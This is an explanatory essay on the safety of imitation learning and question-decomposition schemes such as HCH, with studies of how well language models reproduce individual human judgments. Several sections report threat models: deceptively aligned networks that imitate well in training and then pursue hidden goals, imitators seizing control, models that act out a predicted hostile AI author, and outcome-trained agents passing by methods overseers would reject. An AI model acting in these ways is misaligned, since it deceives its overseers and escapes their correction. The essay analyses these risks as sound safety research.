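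His example concerns the limits on human planning. Marta might think about the library's next few years and settle for a good enough result. A model could learn that she plans but not where she stops, and then plan for the indefinite future or try to get as much as possible of whatever she seemed to want. The unlimited version may even be simpler to describe, so a learner that favours simple explanations would find it more easily.

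Krueger himself listed several objections, including that mistakes in imitating a person may be fairly harmless and that developers could restrict the model to forms that don't plan. He said he was very uncertain about how much the problem matters.

In the discussion of *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, one reader objected that Christiano's later proposals imitate only a small part of human behaviour. A person who splits a simple question into simpler ones does little long-range planning, and a model might learn such steps exactly. The objection is strong for the human predictor H', which has to learn only how Marta asks sub-questions and combines the answers. It is weaker for M, which learns to give a whole tree's answer in one step, because that answer may depend on a great deal of planning. The reader accepted that the problem returns with M, and pointed to Christiano's hope that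 a stronger overseer would look inside the model during training.

The other objection was that a hostile imitator would be detected. If the person could seize control of the laboratory by force but never does, even a simple second model trained to distinguish the imitator from the person would notice an imitator that tried. Subtler plans would be harder to detect, and the second model might need access to the imitator's internal workings. Krueger replied that he was concerned with what people would build in practice, and that he didn't expect anyone to achieve imitation that such a model couldn't detect, at least not on a deadline.

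### Cohen and Hutter's case for safety

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, who both worked on the imitator that asks for help, are much more optimistic about imitation than about training for reward. They point out in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025) that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would be an extremely poor imitation of anybody, but an advanced imitator should imitate well. They conclude that anyone who predicts the opposite needs a careful argument, and they reply to six arguments for that prediction.

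They reply to Krueger that a model clever enough to take over the world should be clever enough to distinguish human plans from optimal ones. People never plan optimally in the relevant sense, because even their most thorough projects don't begin by seizing all available resources. A predictor also has to account for all its data, and it would be needlessly complicated to explain that data by supposing that people act like people in most contexts and like perfect optimisers in a few.

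That reply is strong if training reaches the best explanation. But Krueger has suggested that a neural network might suddenly learn to plan and add the human restrictions afterwards, so for a period it would plan without them. Cohen and Hutter expect an advanced learner to make the small correction that leads to a better explanation. Neither side offers an experiment to show how long such a period would last or whether a model could do harm during it.

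Cohen and Hutter's longest discussion of neural networks concerns deceptive alignment, an idea from Hubinger and co-authors. Part of a network might have its own goal, imitate the person well during training so that training leaves it unchanged, and pursue the goal once people rely on the model. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part would need to represent itself as a program on Earth that will still exist after the next training update, and predicting a person doesn't require that. It would also do very little, since another part of the network must work out what the person would write and the deceptive part would only approve the result each time. "A rock could do that", they write, so training should gradually remove the deceptive part or put its parameters to better use. They don't claim this argument is conclusive, because it depends on how future networks are built.

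The other four arguments come from Yudkowsky, Christiano and the writer Gwern Branwen. Christiano thinks only that his might be right for the systems people will build, and Branwen offered his as a scenario worth discussing.

| Argument | How an imitator might become dangerous | Cohen and Hutter's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's attention director | Good prediction requires choosing what to compute. The part that chooses wants accuracy, so it takes over the world to get more of it. | That part needs to understand only the computation it directs. It has never seen its choices affect anything outside. |
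| Christiano's Cartesian demon | The predictor considers the possibility that intelligent beings elsewhere are producing its data, and that they will insert a well-timed "mistake". | An explanation with such beings in it is more complicated than one that produces the same data without them. |
| Branwen's character destiny | The predictor continues a story in which it is a superintelligence that takes over. | A human author doesn't know how to take over the real world, so the story wouldn't contain a plan that works. |
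| Yudkowsky's rational subroutine | A model that simulates human planning contains a planner, which could plan to gain control over people. | The planner only returns a plan. Nothing inside the imitator carries it out. |

Most of these replies appeal to simplicity. They make takeover by an imitator look unlikely, but avoiding takeover is a low standard. An imitation of Marta could flatter the council, hide a cost or neglect the staff, as plenty of real people do, without coming close to causing human extinction. The trust premise requires the imitation to have the good intentions and caution of one chosen person, and an argument from what no human has ever done can't show that it does.

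### From one imitator to a tree

Cohen and Hutter discuss a single imitator of human actions. Their reasoning applies fairly well to a node in a question tree, provided the questions at that node resemble those the person answered in training, but it is harder to extend to the whole tree.

The reply to Branwen shows why. A story by a human author can't contain a working plan for taking over the world, because no human knows one. But researchers want HCH because a very large tree could work out things that no human knows. The more the tree can work out, the less this limit on human ability protects anyone. Safety then depends on what the people in the tree would be willing to do, and on whether they would recognise a dangerous plan when each of them saw only a small piece of it.

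Distillation also changes what M imitates after the first round, from Marta alone to Marta together with her helpers. Even if M becomes indistinguishable from that system, it is only as safe as that system. Yudkowsky made a related demand that good intentions survive first when a model inexactly imitates a person, and again when a second model inexactly imitates a group of the first models.

The attention-director reply also becomes less secure. It relies on the predictor's choices having no visible effects outside the computation while a prediction is under way. In a tree, one node's output becomes part of the next node's input, and in the 2018 algorithm it also influences later training data, so a model could encounter the consequences of its own answers. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes how a model that looks ahead might choose early answers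 that make later ones easier to predict, if developers repeatedly feed its predictions back into it.

None of this shows that a tree of safe imitators would be dangerous. Christiano's answer to Yudkowsky was that misalignment results from particular pressures to optimise, not simply from combining harmless parts. If neither the imitators nor the way they split questions adds such pressures, the tree should be free of them. So the argument for safe imitators can support the trust premise at each node, but the composition premise needs a separate defence.

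### When the predicted author is an AI

All of these arguments depend on the model predicting a person. Hubinger, Jermyn and their co-authors question whether large language models do this. They think it is useful to regard such a model as a predictor of whatever process produced its training text. Given the start of a document, the model has to infer what sort of author probably wrote it. If it infers that the author is an AI, it will predict what that AI would write next, and the good intentions of humans will offer no protection.

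One small example comes from a version of GPT-3.5 that wrote an article about the future of AI. It gave the author's name as Sophia when asked at the beginning of the article, but as "an AI writer" when asked at the end. The text may have changed the model's estimate of who was writing, though OpenAI had also trained this version to follow instructions, which could have made it more likely to name an AI.

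The problem should grow because AI systems write an increasing share of the text on the internet, and an even larger share of the best work in fields where they surpass people. In 1990 a superb game of chess was almost certainly played by a human grandmaster, but by 2022 a strong enough game almost certainly came from a computer. A request for an exceptionally good answer therefore also suggests that no person wrote the answer.

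The danger is greatest if the model predicts a powerful AI that is trying to mislead its readers. Suppose the model assigns a one-in-a-million probability to a hostile superintelligence that would write whatever the developers hope to see. If they ask for text that people would produce with a probability of only one in ten million, the hostile author becomes ten times as likely as the human one. This matters even if the model isn't superintelligent. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher whose advice nobody should follow because they are trying hard to write what a malicious superintelligence would write.

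Question trees were meant to keep each request modest, which should help because people write about things like visitor counts and heating bills every day. But many proposals feed answers from one part of the tree into another, which can make later prompts very unlikely as human documents. For example, a prompt might contain a year's worth of research that appeared overnight. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that their concern rules out most methods that split reasoning into steps and pass the results along, at least for models of this kind.

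They see more promise in separate runs that don't share their outputs, but if each run has an independent probability p of predicting a deceptive AI, developers can expect to meet one after about 1/p runs. If p is one in a thousand, a tree of thirteen nodes would probably be unaffected, but a tree of a billion nodes would contain about a million that predict a deceptive AI.

Amplification adds another difficulty because it trains the model on text that AI systems wrote. In the 2018 algorithm, M learns from answers that H' produced, so it would be correct to infer that their author is an AI. This is less of a problem for H', which learns from transcripts in which Marta wrote the sub-questions and conclusions herself. A developer who skips those transcripts and asks a general language model to answer as Marta would gives the model much less evidence that the author is Marta.

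Hubinger and colleagues consider several remedies. Developers could label documents with their true source and date, remove AI-written text from the training data, or use only text from before capable AI systems existed. Each remedy is flawed or incomplete. An imperfect filter would let some AI text through, and using only old text would limit what the model can learn. Even a perfect filter might not help if the model predicted that a hostile AI had persuaded a human to write for it. They also suggest not asking for more ability than the model has, because doing so adds risk without improving the answer.

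Later work suggests that what a model has read about AI strongly affects how it behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on text with different amounts of discussion of well-behaved and badly behaved AI. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, while adding documents about aligned AI cut their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later stages of training weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

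This supports the worry that a model may act out the AI character its training text leads it to predict. Developers can respond by changing that text. But Tice and colleagues measured how models behave as AI systems, and improving the AI character's behaviour doesn't make it an accurate imitation of Marta. At the leaf about the unwilling colleague, a model that predicts a considerate AI instead of Marta may give a kind and sensible answer that she would have rejected.

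## How closely language models reproduce human judgments

Researchers have used surveys, psychology experiments and debates to measure how often a model's answers differ from a person's when both are given the same questions. The results depend heavily on whose answer the model should match.

Suppose Marta and two colleagues estimate last Saturday's visits from memory. Marta writes 180, her colleagues write 230 and 280, and the door counter shows 240. A model that always answers 230 matches the group's average and comes within 10 of the correct answer. But it misses Marta's answer by 50 and reproduces none of the variation among the three. HCH requires a model that matches Marta, while many of the best-known results are about matching the group or the correct answer.

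Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, explains why these targets differ. People's errors partly cancel, so the average of the three estimates is off by only 10, while the individual estimates are off by about 37 on average. People also tend to write about what they know, which lets a model answer questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about insects like an entomologist. A model can also combine facts known to different people, or find a pattern in people's records that they overlooked. Finally, it can use tacit knowledge, for instance by learning from people who recognise a good summary more easily than they can write one.

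All of these advantages make the model less like the individual. That helps with the visitor count, but an average of the staff's verdicts on the unwilling colleague might be a compromise that none of them holds. In Cunningham's formal model, a computer that starts with the same assumptions as one human and sees everything she has observed will answer exactly as she does. If the record covers only part of what she has observed, as Marta's transcripts always will, the computer will generally do worse than the human on questions outside the record.

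### Imitating one named person

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports the most encouraging results for individuals. An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and they also filled in surveys and played economic games for real money. In the latest version of the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used what each person had said to predict that person's answers to other questions. The participants answered the same questions again two weeks later, which shows how consistent their own answers are.

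| Basis for the prediction | Share of answers matched on the General Social Survey |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Interview and survey answers, with a model fine-tuned on other participants | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The General Social Survey asks about politics, religion, family and similar subjects. Guessing the most common answer falls 20.2 points short of people's own consistency, and using the interview and survey answers together closes 13.5 points of that gap, or about two thirds. The fine-tuned model, an open-weight Qwen model, closes almost four fifths of it, but only after training on other people's answers to the same questions. A designer would rarely have such answers for a new sub-question deep in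 a tree.

Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contain the answer to about one question in ten and a basis for inferring the answer to about another four in ten. For the other half, the model presumably had to rely on what similar people tend to think.

Choices in the economic games, in which participants divided money, trusted a partner or paid into a common pot, were harder to predict. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions from demographic details missed a person's choice by 0.27 on average. Adding the interview and survey answers raised the error to 0.29, no better than predicting the sample's average for everybody. People's own second choices differed from their first by 0.21. The researchers suggest that interviews reveal people's stated values better than they reveal how those values turn into behaviour. This matters for the trust premise because designers want an imitation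 of Marta to be as careful as she is, and it may not learn that from her description of how careful she is.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports much weaker results with new questions. A digital twin is a model that stands in for one real person. To make each twin, the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 one person's answers from the *Twin-2K-500* dataset (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), for which 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions over about two and a half hours. The twins then took those people's places in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article.

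Accuracy here is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, with distance measured as a fraction of the answer scale. The twins scored 0.748. Models given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, a model given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. On average, the twins' answers were closer to those of the model given no information (a distance of 0.175) than to those of the people they represented (0.252).

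The twins were better at ranking people: across participants, their answers had an average correlation of 0.20 with the real ones, compared with 0.15 for the demographic models. Peng and colleagues explain how the ranking can improve while accuracy stays the same. Two similar people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A demographic model answers 3 for both, and the twins answer 3 and 5. Both methods are off by one point for each person, but the twins put the two people in the right order. An imitation of Marta could likewise correctly show that she cares more about fairness than her colleagues do and still give fairness the wrong weight in the decision about Sundays.

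The two studies differ in their models, data and questions, so no single factor explains the gap. Park and colleagues also found that their model tended towards generic answers when it was given only demographics. Given the interview and survey answers, it agreed with the person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64%. A newer model may be part of the reason, but Peng and colleagues tried several others, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and never raised the correlation above 0.23. The novelty of their questions probably matters too.

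A model can also score well without imitating the individual at all. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) points out that studies of individuals usually omit comparisons with methods that use no language model, so readers can't tell whether the model beats a table of demographic averages. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) finds that models asked for a person's personality scores often stay close to typical scores, which keeps the average error low without capturing the individual. An imitation of Marta should at least predict her answers better than a guess based on what most librarians would say.

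### Group answers and assistant training

Predicting how a whole group will divide is a different task, and Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, tested 45 models on it with 20 datasets. Let P be the distribution of people's answers, Q the model's prediction, and U an even split among the options. The total variation distance, TVD, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. Apart from an adjustment for each dataset, the score is

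S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U)).

A perfect prediction scores 100, and a prediction no better than an even split scores 0. Suppose 80% of the library's staff would ask for volunteers and 20% would require someone to work. An even split is off by 30 percentage points. A model that predicts 95% and 5% is off by 15 percentage points, half as much, so it scores 50.

The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Scores rose with model size, so newer models may do better, but extra time to reason didn't help. The models predicted answers to opinion surveys better than responses to moral dilemmas or risky choices. On scheming attitudes and belief in conspiracies, even the best models often did worse than predicting an even split of answers. Scores fell by one to five points when the models had to predict a particular group instead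 of the general population, and by almost ten when religious practice defined the group. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ most, so these losses are probably larger than they would be on most questions.

Training a model as an assistant can make these predictions better or worse, depending on how much people disagree. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models, which had learned only to predict text, with versions trained to follow instructions. The training improved scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agree, but the benefit shrank as disagreement grew (a correlation of −0.94), and the assistants did worse than the base models on the most divided questions. Part of the difference may come from the method, since the researchers read the base models' predictions from next-word probabilities but asked the assistants to state percentages.

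The two directions of KL divergence help explain the pattern. Ordinary training on human text heavily penalises a model for leaving out an answer that people give. The reinforcement learning used to make an assistant works in the other direction and encourages the model to concentrate on one highly rated answer.

Even in a copy of one person, who gives one answer at a time, too little variation would remove rare objections like the one in the Arbital discussion. The same pressure can make imitations of different people too similar. Peng and colleagues found less variation among the twins than among the real people for 154 of the 164 outcomes. In the study by Park and colleagues, the standard deviation of simulated survey answers was 70% of the real figure when the simulations were given demographic details, and 87% when they were given the interview and survey answers.

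Developers can instead train models to reproduce the variety in human answers. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) cites SOCRATES, a model fine-tuned on individuals' responses in experiments, which came 26% closer than its base model to the distribution of human answers in studies outside its training data.

### Predicting a choice and producing a sequence

Centaur is the largest attempt to train a model directly on human decisions. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) made Centaur by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 on data from 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made more than 10 million choices. They held back a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur's average loss on those people's choices was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama, which means that Centaur typically gave the choice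 a person made a probability of about 64%, and Llama about 56%.

Centaur also predicted people's choices better than Llama when the experimenters changed the story around a familiar task from spaceships to magic carpets, when they added a third option to a two-option game, and when they used logic problems, which the training data had excluded. These tests show that it can generalise to new people and somewhat new situations, but not that it can become a lasting copy of one person, since it learns about each participant only from the choices that person has already made in the experiment.

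A model can look better than it is when it relies on a person's earlier choices to predict the next one. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which one of two options wins more often until the odds reverse halfway through. A rule that repeats the player's last choice will predict most of the player's moves correctly, but if it has to play by itself, it will tend to keep choosing the losing option.

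The researchers let Centaur play 100 rounds of such a game on its own. It predicted choices better than Llama, but it adapted less clearly to the reversal, and in some runs it never switched. Their standard in this game was a simple mathematical model of learning, not human players. In a second game, they compared Centaur with people. Unlike people, it didn't explore more when it had more turns left. Binz and colleagues had reported human-like scores and exploration in simulations of the same game, so the outcome seems to depend on which features of behaviour are measured.

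A low error rate for the human predictor H' on transcripts in which Marta chose the earlier sub-questions doesn't show that H' would split a whole question as she would.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, argue that Centaur is fundamentally limited in understanding instructions. A commentator in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* replies that they tested only four tasks and that Centaur still performed best when it had the full context, but thinks their work shifts the burden of proof.

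### Models in place of human judges

Oversight researchers often use a weak model as a cheap substitute for a person judging a stronger model. Two common formats are debate between two strong models and consultancy, in which one strong model argues for a single answer that is wrong half the time.

According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), experiments have found that both human and model judges are less accurate under consultancy than under debate. The benefit of debate over no help at all is less consistent. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), debate gave model judges little or no advantage over answering directly, except on tasks where the debaters could read a text that the judge could not.

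In a later study, people did benefit from debates without a hidden text. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while that of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. In most other settings, the model judges made no comparable gain.

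The comparison is somewhat uneven, because these two models already answered most of the questions correctly and had less room to improve. The researchers had also balanced the human sample so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Still, someone who tested debate only on models could have wrongly concluded that it doesn't help people.

When several people judged a debate and the researchers weighted their votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. None of the group methods significantly improved the models' accuracy, even with more judges. In a study by Wen and colleagues, human critics improved on one another's answers. The study also tried the scheme with AI critics alone, and Wen and colleagues suggest that AI critiques would need to be more diverse to work as well. So evidence that voting or repeated criticism makes a tree of people more reliable doesn't automatically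 apply to a tree of imitations.

Equal accuracy doesn't make a model a good substitute for people, because the two may still disagree on many individual claims. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about the disease. After a debate, people were right 70.1% of the time, and ordinary model judges were right 69.8% of the time. If each had judged the same true-or-false claims once, they could have agreed on anywhere from 40% of the claims to nearly all of them. With independent errors, they would agree on 58%.

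Rahman and colleagues also gave models the backgrounds and beliefs of human judges to make them judge as those people would. These models were right 78.5% of the time, 8.4 percentage points above the people they imitated. The researchers see this as promising for oversight, and it is, if the aim is to find the truth. But the gap in accuracy means that the models must have answered differently from the people on at least 8% of comparable judgments.

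A model may also rank answers as people do but score them higher or lower. In *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), some models' ratings of debate speeches agreed with human ratings about as well as the human raters agreed with one another, but strong models tended to give lower scores than people did. Such a model could replace a person in choosing between two answers, but it would reject too many answers if it applied that person's minimum score.

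Subjective questions are harder to check because they have no answer key. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) used a model judge throughout. It lists this as a limitation and warns that a model judge may not reproduce human judgment where the judge's prior beliefs matter.

### Unusual questions and judgments of value

A deep question tree is likely to produce questions that nobody has asked in quite that form. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested a similar case by rewriting 30 moral scenarios from earlier research. They changed the meaning of each scenario by altering only a few words, sometimes a single letter. Then 374 people rated either the original or the new versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and four models rated both.

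| Original scenario, then the new one | People's average | GPT-4o-mini's average |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him, then to shave him | −2.94, then 0.48 | −3.90, then −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully, then rightfully, convicted prisoners | 2.60, then −1.35 | 3.86, then 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats, then rats | −2.78, then 1.24 | −3.96, then −1.59 |

On the original scenarios, the models' ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.97 to 0.99. On the new ones, the correlations fell to 0.46 to 0.64. Centaur, a Llama model further trained on millions of human choices, had a correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.64 for the Llama model it came from, so the extra training had not helped here.

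All four models are several generations old, and current ones probably respond to a changed word more reliably. The experiment still shows how misleading a test on familiar cases can be, since a correlation of 0.99 on those cases did not predict the results on unfamiliar ones. Similarly, Peng and colleagues' twins strongly favoured a preselected option in a well-known published experiment, as people do, but not in a newly designed one. The twins also tracked individuals less well on political questions and on questions where one answer sounds more respectable than the others, and whether the library may oblige an unwilling colleague to work is a question of that kind.

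People disagreed more with each other about many of the odd scenarios. When the beard scenario was changed so that the elder only got a shave, the standard deviation of their ratings rose from 1.80 to 2.26. Even a model that had learned the average rating perfectly would therefore be a poor guide to what one person thinks about the questions that designers had chosen that person to answer.

None of these experiments had a model imitate how a particular person splits questions and combines the answers. A direct test would record Marta doing both on sub-questions from real trees, and have her repeat some of them weeks later. Designers could then check whether the imitation matches her as closely as she matches her own earlier work, and more closely than a model of a typical librarian does. They would need to report separately the questions on which she differs from a typical librarian, because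 a generic model would do well on the others.

The survey figures allow a rough estimate for Marta's tree. If its four splitting and combining nodes were independent multiple-choice questions, and Marta repeated her earlier choice on each 79.5% of the time, she would repeat all four about 40% of the time. An imitation that matched her on each 72.8% of the time would match all four about 28% of the time. Some of the imitation's departures from her choices are therefore no larger than her own changes of mind. But her changes may go in either direction, while the twins' errors tended towards the generic answer. Consulting the same imitation again would not remove that bias.

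## General assistant models at every node

Most programs that now split up questions with language models put a general assistant model at every node and don't try to imitate Marta or anyone else. *Recursive Language Models*, from December 2025, is a useful example because its method is simple and its experiments separate the effect of recursion from the effect of other tools.

### One run, step by step

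The method handles very long inputs. GPT-5 can read 272,000 tokens at once, but its answers often get worse well before that limit. The program therefore stores the user's text as a variable in a Python session instead of showing it to the model. The model can write code in the session, run it and look at the output.

Suppose the council has received 3,000 letters about Sunday opening and asks how many residents of each neighbourhood support it. A run could go like this:

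1. The program tells the model how long the text is, shows it the first few lines, and explains how to reach the rest.
2. The model writes code that prints a few passages, which reveal that every letter begins with an address.
3. The model writes a loop that sends each letter to a separate model with the question "Does this letter support Sunday opening, yes or no?" The code collects the answers in a list.
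4. More code sorts the answers by neighbourhood and counts them.
5. The model stores the totals in a variable called Final, and the program returns them.

After each turn, the program adds the model's code to its history, but only the length and first part of the code's output, which keeps the history short. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the top node has room for 136 turns, and a single turn can start thousands of sub-calls. The example above is a tree of 3,001 nodes, 3,000 of which are leaves.

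No model is prompted to answer as a particular person would. For example, a resident might write that Sunday opening is fine as long as nobody has to work against their will. Marta might count that letter as opposed until the council had settled the staffing. The model at the leaf gives its own answer instead of hers, and the model at the top has already limited that answer to yes or no. The nodes can also use different models, as in the main experiments, where GPT-5 ran at the top and the smaller GPT-5-mini answered the sub-calls.

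### What the recursion added

The researchers varied how deep the calls could go. At depth 0 the model has the Python session but cannot call other models. At depth 1 it can call ordinary models, and at greater depths the models it calls can make calls of their own. The scores below are out of 100.

| Task | GPT-5 alone | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a large body of code | 24 | 58 | 62 | 66 | 58 |
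| Research questions over 1,000 documents | 0 | 88 | 91.3 | 92 | 92 |
| Questions that depend on almost every line of a long list (OOLONG) | 44 | 36 | 56 | 56.5 | 58 |
| Questions that depend on almost every pair of lines | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58 | 65.5 | 76 |

GPT-5 alone scored zero on the research questions because the documents were at least six million tokens long and didn't fit in its context window. Most of the improvement on these questions came from storing the text outside the model. OpenCode, a commercial-style coding agent that kept the documents in a file, scored 94, slightly better than any recursive version.

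Recursion helped more when the program had to interpret nearly every line. On the task about pairs, OpenCode scored only 4.8 with the text in a file. That test has 20 questions, so the exact scores are uncertain, but the gap is very large.

Deeper recursion often worsened the results of a different model, Qwen3-Coder. On the questions about code, its score fell from 66 without sub-calls to 44 at depth 3. Qwen3-Coder often made syntax errors when it wrote the programs that manage the sub-calls, and at greater depths every model below it could make the same errors. A model that answers sub-questions well enough can therefore still lack the skill to ask them.

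The way a model splits a problem can matter as much as its answers. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% by itself and 50.6% with recursive calls. But recursive calls lowered its score in mathematics from 26% to 5.6%, and in computer science from 40.4% to 11%. When the researchers added hints about how to split the problems, these scores rose to 32% and 46%, and the overall score to 65.6%. Christiano and colleagues had identified this splitting and combining as the human contribution to a tree. The researchers could use an answer key to check that the hints helped, but the council has none for checking whether the model should have asked about fairness to the staff.

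### Training models to recurse

The same researchers also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 selected runs by Qwen3-Coder, and its scores rose by a median of 28%. The training focused on the work of the top node, because a good general model can already answer sub-questions. This resembles the training of H' in the 2018 algorithm, except that Qwen3-8B learned its steps from another model. The researchers also trained an even smaller model on an artificial retrieval task, rewarding it only for correct answers, and it then handled inputs about sixteen times as long as those in training.

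Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect such gains. Their model has two tools. One opens a fresh context that contains only the sub-question, and the other returns only the answer. They prove that if each context can hold S tokens, with S at least as long as the problem, the recursive model can solve any problem that a computer can solve in

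2^O(S) steps,

where O(S) means at most some constant multiple of S. A model that keeps all its work in one context of that size can solve only problems that need a comparable amount of memory, however cleverly it summarises. This is a precise version of the hope that many limited nodes can do together what none could do alone. The proof assumes that no node makes a mistake, and it may require a tree of exponential depth.

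In their experiments, computer programs produced the training steps without any human judgment, as with the hand-written H of 2018. One model learned from records of a backtracking search through logic puzzles, and another from an exact solver for Go on a four-by-four board.

A follow-up paper, *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), supports giving each node only its own question. One model was trained on complete records of nested calculations, and another was trained on the same records but given only the current sub-problem. With enough data, both did well on problems like those in training, but on somewhat longer problems only the first model's accuracy collapsed. When the result of an inner calculation stays in the complete record and happens to equal the final answer, a model can learn to copy it instead of calculating. The second model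 could not learn to do this because its input did not include that result.

This advantage depends on the assumption that the correct answer to a sub-problem depends only on its wording. That is true for arithmetic, but it was not true for the film reviews or the request for a dance in *Pride and Prejudice*, where the missing context determined the right answer.

### Where people still influence an assistant

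Nobody's answers are the target for an assistant at a node, but people influence it in several ways.

| Source of influence | What it teaches the model | A person's answer or a high score? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | How a document like this usually continues | What people tend to write, though no one in particular, and some of the authors are AI systems |
| Demonstrations | How a demonstrator handled similar requests | What a person would do, if a person wrote them |
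| Ratings | Which answers raters prefer, or a model of those raters | What earns a high score |
| Written principles | What the developer wants the assistant to value, and why | Neither, until someone turns the principles into examples or scores |
| Tests of task success | Whether the code ran or the answer matched | What earns a high score |

Pretraining is the stage of training closest to HCH, because it teaches a model to predict human text. But that text comes from a vast number of authors, and later training changes how the model uses its predictions. A node can learn from demonstrations what a person would do, but models now write many of these demonstrations, as Qwen3-Coder did for the smaller Qwen.

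Written principles are a newer kind of influence. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out what Anthropic intends its Claude models to value and how they should behave, and Anthropic uses it in training. Its listed authors include several Claude models. Such a document can bring a great deal of human thought to every node, but the model still has to apply it. For example, "Treat staff fairly" doesn't settle whether a librarian with a sick parent may refuse a Sunday shift, and the tree was supposed to obtain Marta's decision on that question.

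Scores also differ in what they reward. In a 2023 discussion, Christiano distinguished rewards for outcomes from what he called process-based reinforcement learning, in which an overseer judges a proposed action before anyone carries it out, perhaps after reading a justification or a debate about it. The reward doesn't depend on the action's outcome. Christiano thought this was about as safe as imitation and more likely to produce competitive systems, because imitation alone loses ability and picks up odd habits. Hubinger's worry about approval-based amplification applies here too, since an action can look good to the overseer without being good. Tests of task success reward the outcome, so a model gets credit for any method that passes, including ones the overseer would have rejected.

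### Christiano's case for agents made of language models

Christiano argued in 2023 that language-model agents are an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. In the systems he had in mind, each part is a language model that does a task people can understand and passes on its results in a form people can read. His example was AutoGPT, an early program that let a language model set itself tasks in pursuit of a goal. Such an agent takes steps that a person would rate highly, given the goal. The model's prediction of what humans would do therefore affects every step, and Christiano expected even the models of that time to avoid a sub-plan that people would find unacceptable. Developers also do not need to define a measurable goal for the whole system. An agent trained on such a goal might learn to satisfy it in an unwanted way.

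He also gave reasons that don't depend on human-like steps. If splitting tasks makes a system more capable, developers can reach a given level of ability with weaker individual models. He thought deceptive models were less likely when training optimised smaller parts and people designed the connections between them. Readable connections also give people more places to see what the system is doing and to intervene. At a given level of ability, he would rather rely on agents built from language models than on a single larger model.

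The first part of the argument treats what a person would do and what they would rate highly as the same thing. The two can differ, as Marta's estimates of 480 and 430 euros did, and an agent that guesses ratings is closer to approval-based amplification than to imitation.

### Habryka's objections and later developments

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, doubted that Christiano's description fitted real systems. He wrote that AutoGPT didn't work and that, apart from very contrived cases, he knew of no task where handing sub-problems to separate copies of a model beat good prompting. Another reader mentioned Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft by writing code, whose designers had shown that its separate components improved its play. Habryka agreed it was a good example.

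Habryka also denied that models work by combining human steps. Language models contain information on far more subjects than any person knows about. When Habryka used a coding model, it usually produced the whole solution at once, faster than he could type and in a way that seemed alien to him as a programmer. Christiano replied that these models learned nearly all the facts they use from people. He thought they had also learned to reason in writing almost entirely by copying people who did so.

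Habryka and Christiano disagreed most sharply about training. Habryka expected developers to train agents end to end in complicated environments, rewarding them for the final result. He thought agents would then do more of their planning internally, and what they wrote down would become a less faithful account of it. Christiano expected end-to-end training to make only a marginal difference, probably smaller than the difference made by training on human ratings. He gave a 50% chance that splitting problems among separate contexts would clearly improve performance, by about as much as letting a model reason in writing.

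The evidence since then mostly supports Christiano on the value of splitting. *Recursive Language Models* introduced the task about pairs, so Habryka could fairly call it contrived. But the paper also reports gains on OOLONG, which others had designed, and on the long reasoning problems.

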